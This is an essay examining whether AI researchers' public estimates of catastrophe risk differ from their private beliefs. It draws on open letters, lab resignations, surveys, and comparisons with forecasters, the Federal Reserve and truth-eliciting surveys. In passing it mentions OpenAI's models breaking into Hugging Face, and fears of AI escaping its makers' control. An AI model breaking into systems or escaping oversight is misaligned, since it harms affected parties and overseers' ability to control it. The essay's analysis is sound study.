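The best reply to the charge that Coxon was advertising is that he gave up his Anthropic shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* that employees have to stay six months to keep their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had wanted to profit from the publicity, he would have waited two more months. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain from a general boom in AI stocks, but he attacked OpenAI as well. Like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of real concern but poor evidence of any specific probability. It is also not evidence about colleagues who stayed and presumably kept their shares.

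The posts would also have been strange advertisements, since Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and Hubinger told prospective investors that Anthropic had no plan for its most important technical problem. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a ban on superintelligence. Many people understandably took Hubinger's post for a blunder.

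Sam Altman's record suggests that commercial pressure can also make people play down the danger. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when he was running a very valuable company, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. He may simply have changed his mind. But the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly dismissed the danger too, which would be odd if warning about it helped sell AI. In early September 2026, Altman was again warning about the pace of AI, around the time he told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done a "terrible job" of explaining its benefits.

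The share sale also gives employees legal reasons to be careful. Anthropic and OpenAI must describe the risks of their business to investors, and Reuters reported in late September that Anthropic planned to mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Readers can infer little about anyone's beliefs from such a warning, because lawyers list whatever might later lead to a lawsuit and attach no probabilities. But a company about to sell shares has good reason to discourage staff from speaking off the cuff about the same risks, which may be why Marks stressed that he spoke only for himself. Silence from everyone else at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that they are not worried.

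So marketing is a poor explanation of why Coxon and Hubinger spoke, though it is a better explanation of why a company might put up with them.

Other critics accept that the researchers are sincere but dispute their beliefs. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that the companies are driven by an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. Lambert says that people at the labs work with "religious energy" and thinks that living among them would distort anyone's judgement, though he admits that they have forecast AI's progress better than he has. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, because he doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human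 help. If these critics are right, the researchers are honestly reporting probabilities that are too high.

### What private conversations can prove

Coxon's claim about private fear is hearsay about unnamed people. It still has some value, because he had three years inside two companies to listen, and three colleagues backed him publicly at some risk to themselves. But if only a hundred of a lab's thousand researchers were frightened, someone in Coxon's position could still hear frightened talk every week and easily find three people to confirm it. The other nine hundred would have little reason to post that they felt fine. Lambert, who knows many people at the labs, thinks a substantial group share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority.

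Coxon has also described a difference in tone, and people can express more fear in private without changing their estimate. An executive who believes the probability is 10% can tell a reporter 10% and then tell a colleague over dinner that he can't sleep, without contradicting himself. To show that people adjust their estimates in public, Coxon would need to have heard someone give one number in private and a different one in public for the same outcome and date.

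Researchers face social pressure in private conversations too. Like Kuran and Sunstein's graduate student, a researcher may suit the message to the audience, sounding sensible to the press and grave to colleagues who regard worry as a sign of seriousness. If the respectable number is 5% on television and 40% at work, someone who believes 20% will feel pressure to understate it in public and overstate it to colleagues. A gap between the two statements shows that at least one differs from what the researcher believes, but not which one.

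Marks's remark about seniority would be more useful if somebody checked it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of academics and others, seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were. Anthropic may well be different. Its senior staff see unreleased models and may be worried by what they have seen. But many will also have joined early, when a small company founded over safety concerns mostly attracted people who were already worried. Anthropic could separate these explanations with an anonymous poll that asked for each person's rank, starting date and probability of extinction by a fixed year.

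Axios also cites people it doesn't name. Its journalists had been talking for months to "dozens of people inside these companies" (Anthropic and OpenAI) and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". The journalists thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen models that the public hadn't.

This supports Coxon's picture of widespread worry, and people who talk to a reporter anonymously have less reason to sound sensible. But dozens of people could be a small minority of the staff, and those who talk to reporters are rarely typical of their colleagues. Axios also describes a mood and gives no probabilities for these people. Their access to unreleased models makes it harder to interpret Hubinger's statement in September that the risk from "present models" was low, because he didn't say whether he meant only publicly available models.

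### Whether speaking out became easier

Coxon posted on Tuesday afternoon, and Hubinger and Marks replied that night. Their fear of AI can't have grown much in a few hours, so his post must have affected their willingness to speak rather than their beliefs. This fits Kuran's account of bandwagons. Agreeing with a colleague is easier than starting the argument, especially if he has already taken most of the blame.

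The anonymous evidence supports this. Seven months earlier, AI safety leaders answering the February 2026 survey gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Hubinger's estimate covered a narrower outcome and a much earlier deadline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a probability above 10% would not have surprised that group, and the public was mostly hearing for the first time what people in the field had already been reporting in anonymous surveys.

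The statements from late September and October are more ambiguous, because researchers had had time to change their minds and plenty of reason to. On the day Coxon resigned, for instance, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Palisade had also sought out people willing to record their concerns. Irving told Reuters that it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct", which suggests that he felt a duty to speak plainly, but not that he had been hiding a higher number.

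Earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views than Coxon's, which had more than 100 million. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because the American public had turned against data centres in the meantime. Lichtenberg also points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike or Sharma.

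People in Palisade's videos said that AI labs celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Even so, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said on camera that nobody knows whether AI will lead to cured cancer, mass unemployment or "maybe all dead".

Lambert complains that the episode has pushed acceptable opinion towards the extremes, leaving only a "very narrow path" for people who take AI's dangers seriously but don't expect extinction. If Lambert is right, the field is splitting into two camps of the kind Kuran modelled, and researchers who privately put the probability of catastrophe at 3% will feel some pressure either to dismiss the risk as nonsense or to say 10% publicly.

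## Open letters, campaigns and the dispute over candour

A researcher who doesn't want to state a probability of catastrophe can still express alarm about AI by signing an open letter. Hundreds of researchers and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed one since 2023. Three of the best-known letters contain no probability, and people with very different estimates have signed them.

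### Three statements without a number

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share these concerns. A forum post announcing the release, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expresses the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. In Kuran's terms, the organisers wanted to start a bandwagon by showing timid researchers that respectable colleagues had already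 spoken.

The sentence leaves open how likely extinction is. Someone who puts it at 1% can sign sincerely, because even that amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If Anyone Builds It, which collects signers' estimates, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023. Two years earlier he had put it at about 20%, and he could have signed the same sentence then. Another signer, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, was asked in 2011 about the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI and guessed "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

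The second statement, from October 2025, demands much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to possible extinction. Someone worried about jobs can therefore sign it even if they find extinction fanciful. People may also refuse to sign because they expect a ban to fail, even if they put the probability of extinction at 50%. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed it before the end of the year.

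The third, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the industry in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Its signers say the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace" progress at the frontier, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the language "notably careful and slightly vague". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape it. The careful language presumably made it easier for Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist to sign, but it also makes the letter weak evidence of what any one signer thinks.

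The comments some signers added are more revealing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list, with 1,134 signers and 70 comments, from the campaign's website on the day of publication. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is "yet dangerous". His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell thinks it is "an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build things smarter than humans when nobody knows how to keep them under control. Nate Kratzer of Meta expects a good outcome but thinks the risk of a catastrophic one is high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he fears a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. The list also included Coxon and Hubinger, six weeks before their posts about extinction, and Carlsmith, who had put the risk at about 5% in 2021.

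Of the 1,134 signers, 267, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public, even though the request was mild and several of their own bosses had signed it. Some may simply have disliked publicity. But if so many people hesitate to put their names to a statement that gives no probability, we should expect some of them to hesitate to state one publicly as well.

### What a signature reveals

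The best evidence on why people sign comes from signers of an earlier and longer letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and warned of losing control of civilisation. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers and heard back from 37.

Most of the 37 did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, so their signatures did not indicate a high p(doom). The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and a third hadn't read the whole letter. Hardly any of them expected a pause. They signed to give companies an excuse for caution, or to get regulators and the public to pay attention. As one of them, Benjamin Rosman, put it, "You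 weigh it up." The sample is small, and signers who feared extinction may have been either more or less inclined to explain themselves to students.

A person signs a statement when they think the benefits of signing outweigh the drawbacks, and their probability of catastrophe is only one factor in that judgement. Take the hundred researchers from earlier, half of whom believe 2% and half 30%, for an average of 16%. Suppose we ask them all to sign, and 60% of the first group and 90% of the second agree. The signers' average is then about 19%, so a signature should raise our estimate of a researcher's probability by only three points. We would learn more from a refusal, because the average among those who refused is about 8%. But organisers don't usually publish the names of people who said no, and someone missing from the list may never have been asked.

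*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that asked people both for a probability and for their opinion of the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Before the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of respondents agreed with the sentence, but only 57% put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 40% or more. At least 36% must therefore have agreed while putting the risk below 40%, which is at least five in six of the 43% who gave such low estimates. The paper also cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and most of them had probably never thought about a probability.

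### How a treaty proposal quotes its numbers

Campaigners who want numbers have to take them from other sources. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence. All four main authors work at MIRI. Early in the paper, they cite surveys and famous people to show that the danger is widely recognised, and most of these citations can be checked against the originals.

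| What the proposal cites | Year in the text | What the original adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Many" put extinction from AI at around 10% | None | The survey question also covered disempowerment, and its median was 5% |
| 38% of AI researchers gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | Nothing of importance |
| Bengio: 20% that it "turns out catastrophic" | 2023 | He included deliberate misuse by people |
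| Amodei: 10–25% | None | The range cites interviews from 2023 and 2025, with different wording |
| Altman: "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | None | He wrote this in 2015 and thought other threats more certain to happen |
| Musk: a "fundamental risk" to civilisation | None | He said this in 2017 |

Scher and colleagues quote the 38% carefully, giving the year, the outcome and the condition that AI must first outperform humans at every task, which newspapers usually drop. They are less precise about Bengio, since his 20% follows a sentence about misaligned AI. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he preferred to break the question into better-defined events, and one of the statements he asked experts to judge assumes that no relevant regulation is in place. Readers can't tell whether the 20% assumes this too, which matters in an argument for regulation.

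The proposal uses one quotation, that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", to describe the outcome for Amodei's whole range, and cites a podcast from October 2023 and an Axios event from September 2025. But the 25% he gave at the Axios event was for the vaguer "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the original report, is itself ambiguous, because it explains the question as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while Amodei said he hated the term p(doom) and answered in his own words. Axios kept those words when it repeated the figure a year later.

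The quotations from Altman and Musk have lost the most context. Scher and colleagues introduce them as the views of "OpenAI's Sam Altman" and "xAI's Elon Musk", but neither company existed when the men made these remarks, and only the reference list gives the dates. Scher and colleagues also omit Altman's next sentence in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he says that other threats, such as an engineered virus, are "more certain to happen" but unlikely to kill everyone. He ranked superintelligence first for how much it could destroy, but a reader of the shortened quotation could easily think he meant it was the most likely threat.

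These changes make the experts' views seem more recent and more united than they were, but don't raise the numbers much. The proposal uses a probability far below the one its authors' colleagues gave. MIRI staff averaged 80% in Bensinger's 2021 survey, whereas Scher and colleagues ask how governments should respond "even if" the chance of extinction were only 10%. Starting from a lower figure is a sensible way to argue with people who disagree. Two sections later, however, the proposal drops the "even if" and calls a 10% chance of extinction "unacceptable", so a hurried reader could mistake 10% for MIRI's own estimate.

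MIRI's other material is uneven in the same way. The If Anyone Builds It page of expert quotations gives a year for every speaker and keeps many of the hedges, including the "undefined time period" attached to a 50% estimate by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. But the page opens with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The 2023 survey was almost four times as large and found 38%. The treaty proposal uses the 38% figure, so MIRI does not always choose the scarier number.

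### Lying, leaving out and choosing what to stress

Some campaigners think the more serious distortion comes from people on their own side who understate their beliefs in public. In an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued that people who privately fear extinction but publicly ask for something milder are being dishonest and defeating their own purpose.

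Many readers objected to the word "lying". In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, one of the two complains about people who replied that a lie of omission isn't a lie, because otherwise you wouldn't need to add "of omission". One reader had argued that leaving things out isn't lying because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. That reader is probably right about the word. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, you lie when you state something you believe to be false, intending your listener to believe it. But a witness can deceive a jury without lying, which is why courts ask for the whole truth.

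A researcher who believes the probability of catastrophe is 40% lies if she tells a senator it is 10%. If he asks whether AI might kill everyone and she talks about cyberattacks to avoid answering, she says nothing false but tries to mislead him about what she thinks. If he invites her to a briefing on cyberattacks and she keeps to that subject, she is only choosing what to emphasize, and he has no reason to feel misled. Cases between the last two are harder to judge. If she briefs him on AI for a year and never mentions extinction, she is probably deceiving him by then, even if each briefing was acceptable on its own.

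A lie adds a false estimate to the public record, while an omission leaves one out, which moves the average of published estimates towards the views of people who speak more. Selective emphasis needn't change any stated probability, but it can change what the public thinks experts believe. Message discipline works mostly through omission and emphasis, so comparing published estimates with private beliefs would miss most of its effect.

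### The case for bluntness and the case for patience

In a post that MIRI published, Soares wants people to say what they believe about AI danger "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. His argument is mainly about how they say it. He thinks listeners notice whether you are ashamed of a belief and will treat it as shameful if you do. He suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the message will go badly. MIRI takes the same approach in its communications strategy, openly asking for a halt.

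Leahy and Alfour's charge that softening warnings is self-defeating has some force. An official who hears only about cyberattacks will prepare for those. He may also assume that experts who feared extinction would have said so, and therefore doubt them when they finally do. Another suggestion is that advisers torn between 25% and 90% sound vague to a politician, although either probability would justify emergency action. One experienced researcher doubted that this happens much, since he knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials for that reason. Another participant found his doubt very implausible, and a third admitted to having been more cautious in public than they now wished.

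Moderation can be defended without defending lying, because people rarely accept a strange conclusion all at once and it can make sense to begin with the part they already find plausible. One reader of Soares's post agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed of a belief, but thought it a mistake to treat the belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. The organisers of the 2023 statement took this gradual approach, and by 2025 tens of thousands of people were willing to sign a call for prohibition. Advances in AI may have contributed more to that change than the organisers did.

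Others worry that a government may decide to build superintelligence before its rivals do if it comes to fear that the technology could overpower everyone. Several signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were aware of this danger. Alex Zhao of OpenAI feared that an arms race with China would lead to terrible risks, while his colleague Dylan Moore wanted tools for slowing down but also wanted America to keep its lead. Those who favour bluntness can answer that a race is more likely if officials hear how powerful AI will be without hearing that its makers may lose control of it. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

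A measured tone can also serve the speaker's interests. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* is, according to its subtitle, about confronting and overcoming the risks of powerful AI, and critics complained that it caricatures the blunter pessimists. Fortune (2026) noted how often he presents the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude as a remedy, and that this sets the company apart from its competitors. The message that the danger is grave but careful companies can manage it is convenient for the head of a company known for being careful, though he may well believe it.

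MIRI is blunt about the danger but objects to p(doom). On the If Anyone Builds It website, it argues partly that listeners may take a high figure to mean that nothing can prevent the disaster, when the speaker means that people could prevent it but probably won't. If everyone gave up for that reason, the forecast might come true. MIRI also complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "like baseball cards". These objections are reasonable, but they are also reasons to leave something out because of how an audience will react, which is what Leahy and Alfour complained about in others.

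MIRI handles compromise in a way that both sides of the dispute could accept. Scher and colleagues let existing AI chips survive under their proposed treaty, although destroying them would be safer, and explain that they gave up some safety to make the treaty politically viable. Readers therefore know both what they want and what they settled for. A researcher could likewise give the audience a cautious probability to plan around and add that her own is higher.

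Even a frankly stated probability can mislead if speaker and listener interpret it differently. Axios suggests that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas to the public it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster just before take-off. Researchers have tested in other fields whether such frankness damages scientists' credibility.

### An audience at Harvard

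Soares had a chance to try out his approach on 11 March 2026, when he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

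Participants were already very worried. Their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Most people didn't change their estimates. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers after little more than an hour.

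Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds much more dramatic than the six-point change in the mean. But audience members chose from seven ranges rather than giving exact figures, and the median moved up by one range, to "60–80%", which has a midpoint of 70%. The question also asked about a scenario in which companies are unimpeded, so quoting the 70% without that condition misrepresents their answers.

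The event measured the opinions of an audience rather than those of AI researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, thirteen were retired, and all had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, although anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. The results suggest that a blunt speaker can make a sympathetic audience slightly more alarmed, at least for an evening. They can't settle Soares's argument with the moderates, because no second audience heard a gentler version of the talk.

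## Experiments and records from other fields

Economists have better evidence than AI researchers on how publicity changes what experts say. They can compare forecasting panels that publish forecasters' names with panels that don't. They can also compare what the officials who set American interest rates said in private meetings before and after learning that transcripts had survived. Psychologists have tested ways of getting honest answers to embarrassing questions. Other experiments have tested whether scientists who speak out lose the public's trust, as many AI researchers seem to fear.

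### Economic forecasters

At the end of each year, Business Week printed dozens of economists' predictions of the next year's output, unemployment and inflation, with their names or firms attached. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used these predictions to look for signs that forecasters were managing their reputations. His sample covered 118 economists and 15 econometric models from 1971 to 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. He reasoned that if forecasters cared only about accuracy, their age shouldn't affect how much their predictions differed from other forecasters'. But as they became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and significantly less accurate.

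Lamont's explanation is that newcomers avoid standing out, while established forecasters can take that risk. Age might also make people stubborn or attached to outdated models. But share analysts show a similar pattern early in their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in 2000 that those with less than three years' experience stayed closer to the consensus than their seniors.

The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters offers a comparison because it doesn't publish names. According to *Surveys of Professionals*, it has about 40 participants each quarter, and researchers can follow them over time by identification number. Stark (1997) repeated Lamont's test on this panel in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He thought a methodological difference between the surveys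 could explain both findings. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, since forecasters can't attract attention with bold forecasts that don't carry their names.

That would be good evidence that naming people changes their forecasts, but the two panels also differ in membership and timing. Later work on named forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates found signs of strategic behaviour but not Lamont's age pattern, so his result may be specific to Business Week.

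Comparing panels may also understate the effect of publicity. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that economists often send an anonymous survey the forecast they have already prepared for the public, because changing it takes effort and gains them nothing. Similarly, an AI researcher who has told three journalists "10%" will probably write 10% on an anonymous form. If she originally shaded that number, her two answers will match and the comparison won't reveal the shading.

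The forecasters Lamont studied apparently gave up some accuracy for reputation, even though everyone could see their errors within a year or so. AI researchers could well be more tempted to do the same, because nobody will ever score their forecasts of extinction.

If Lamont's pattern holds in AI, the estimates researchers give under their own names should vary more among senior researchers than among junior ones, and this difference should shrink when both groups answer anonymously. Seniority had a small effect on the average answer in AI Impacts' survey, but that doesn't test this prediction, because senior researchers could give more extreme estimates in both directions without changing the average.

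### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. When full, it has 19 members: seven Governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional Reserve Banks. Twelve of the 19 vote at any one time. Under Alan Greenspan, who chaired it from 1987 to 2006, the members discussed the economy, Greenspan proposed a rate, the others responded, and then they voted.

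Votes of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) were always public, but members believed their discussions were private, so what they said in private can be compared with how they voted in public. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, coded the Greenspan-era transcripts and found that members disagreed in discussions of the short-term interest rate about 30% of the time, while the official dissent rate was 7.5%. Meade also cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private conference votes and 9% in their published decisions.

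These gaps are weaker evidence of large-scale shading than they seem, because a vote isn't a statement of belief. A member who would prefer a slightly higher rate can honestly vote for the chairman's proposal because she thinks the committee should speak with one voice. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the members' unity to the committee's internal dynamics, in which the chair is uniquely powerful. In this respect, signing an open letter about AI is more like voting on the committee than stating a probability.

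Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members thought that the tapes were the only full record and that staff later erased them. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan disclosed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed agreed to release them with a five-year delay, and from then on members expected the public to read whatever they said. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the debate to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

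Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings from 1989 to 1997, before and after the disclosure. Members became less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they ran the same analysis on the votes, which were public throughout and so should not have changed, and found no effect.

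The raw counts are less reassuring. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) used the same data, left out 1993, and counted dissents among voting members over 32 meetings before that year and 32 after it.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions from voting members | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with Greenspan | 48 | 27 |
| Voted against him | 35 | 13 |
| Disagreed aloud but voted with him | 27 | 16 |

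Spoken disagreement fell by nearly half, from 15% of opinions to 8%. Votes against Greenspan fell even more, by 63%, although publication gave members no new reason to change how they voted. Something else must have made members more agreeable, perhaps Greenspan's growing authority. Meade and Stasavage control for some of this, but how much of the drop in spoken disagreement can be attributed to publicity depends on whether those controls are adequate.

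Swank and colleagues think the real arguments moved to discussions before the meetings. Governors work in the same building and could easily talk there, but the regional presidents didn't attend those discussions. Governors' spoken dissents fell from 17 to 5, while the presidents' fell only from 31 to 22. Laurence Meyer, a Governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the Board's discussions on the day before an FOMC meeting were "a much truer give-and-take" than the meeting itself. Publicity may therefore have moved disagreement out of the meetings more than it reduced it.

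Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to sort the transcripts by topic, concentrating on the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. They found no significant change in the average member's willingness to dissent aloud. They then compared newer members with veterans, on the theory that people who still have a reputation to make should react more. (A former president of the St Louis Fed had once remarked that a young colleague with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the Governors more gently.)

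Newer members did react more. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, they cut their contributions to the policy discussion by about a third of the earlier average and their questions by about half. They also became more likely to go along with Greenspan, but only by 3.5%. That last result is fragile. It loses statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues divide the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40, and they found no significant difference using Meade and Stasavage's own coding of dissent.

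Publicity also had a good effect. In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, newer members used many more numbers and raised a wider range of topics. Their colleagues then picked up more of those topics. The newer members' influence on what Greenspan talked about at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that newer members worked harder because outsiders would judge them, and that this extra effort mattered at least as much as their reluctance to disagree.

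Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, extended the comparison to 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, with 5,570 individual recommendations. After 1993, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among Governors and 4 among regional presidents. They also built a model to estimate how often members would have recommended the right policy if they hadn't cared about their reputations. Concern for reputation moderately improved accuracy overall, because members who habitually favoured high or low rates hid their bias to look impartial. It improved accuracy in recessions but reduced it in booms. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the model, which infers what each member privately knew.

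The Fed evidence complicates the usual assumption that a named number is a distorted version of an honest anonymous one. Someone who fills in an anonymous form between meetings may write the first figure that comes to mind, but might spend a week thinking before publishing a probability under her own name. Her published number could be both different and better, so a gap between named and anonymous answers would not be enough to establish shading. Experimenters could ask respondents how long they had thought about each answer, or require a written justification from everyone.

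AI researchers as a whole have no chairman whose proposal they must accept or oppose, so the size of the Fed effects is weak evidence of how much pressure distorts their stated p(doom). The closest parallel is inside an AI company, where a new employee may hesitate to contradict the chief executive in a message that a court could later make public. If a lawsuit exposed several years of a lab's internal discussions, researchers could repeat the Fed comparison on AI developers. They would have to check whether employees had moved their frank conversations to unrecorded settings.

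### Getting scientists to admit things

Anonymity protects people from embarrassment but gives them no positive reason to be honest. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a way to pay people for honest answers even when nobody can ever check them, which is exactly the difficulty with AI catastrophe. It works like this:

1. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question, such as "Do you think the probability of catastrophe is at least 10%?"
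2. Everyone also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer.
3. The organiser averages the predictions for each answer. (Strictly, he uses the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low predictions than an ordinary average does.)
4. Each person earns an information score, the logarithm of the actual share who gave her answer divided by the average predicted share. It is positive if her answer turned out to be more common than people predicted.
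5. Each person also earns a prediction score, which is highest when her predictions match the actual shares.

Honesty is the better strategy because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that the share of researchers whose honest answer is "yes" is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. A researcher is more likely to think "yes" if the share is 40%, so one who privately thinks "yes" uses Bayes' rule to raise the chance of that share from 50% to 80%, and predicts that 34% of researchers will say yes. One who privately thinks "no" predicts 22%.

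If the true share of yes answers is 40%, the average prediction is about 26%. Those who say yes score log(40/26), or +0.42, and those who say no score −0.20. If the true share is 10%, a yes scores −0.83 and a no scores +0.16. A researcher who privately thinks yes has an expected score of +0.17 if she says yes and −0.12 if she says no, even though she expects most of her colleagues to disagree with her. A researcher who privately thinks no does better by saying no.

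The proof assumes many respondents, shared starting beliefs, and honest answers from everyone else. Few people would work out the incentive for themselves, so they have to take the organiser's word for it. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed such methods, suggests that simpler and more intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

The Bayesian truth serum seems to encourage honest answers in some settings. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than control groups did, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate.

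John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, tried the method on scientists, asking about practices they might not want to admit. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, and 2,155 replied. Respondents reported anonymously whether they had engaged in ten dubious practices, ranging from leaving out some of their measurements to making up data. The researchers promised everyone a donation to charity, but told a randomly chosen group that the amount would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by Prelec's method.

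| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary anonymous survey | Admitted it, with truth incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive had more effect on practices that respondents thought harder to defend. The last row rests on few admissions, but the results suggest that some people hold back even on an anonymous form. John and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how common each practice was and what share of those who had engaged in it would admit it. They used these guesses and the admissions to estimate that nearly one in ten had falsified data. That estimate deserves little weight because it depends on psychologists knowing about misconduct that their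 colleagues conceal.

Fiedler and Schwarz, in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2016), objected that the original questions were ambiguous and that doing something once is different from doing it regularly. When they asked 1,138 German psychologists clearer questions, including how often people did these things, the resulting estimates were much lower. A survey that asked AI researchers whether they had *ever* given a journalist a number they didn't believe would have the same weakness. Many, like the forum participant who twice lowered his estimates in conversation, might say yes, but their published figures could still be sincere.

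The truth serum would suit a survey about AI catastrophe because it needs no outcome to check answers against. But it rewards sincere answers, which can still be badly wrong. A small payment also wouldn't stop someone who wants to raise the survey's average because they think it will influence Congress. And the psychologists were reporting past behaviour, which they could remember, whereas a researcher asked for a probability may have no exact belief to report.

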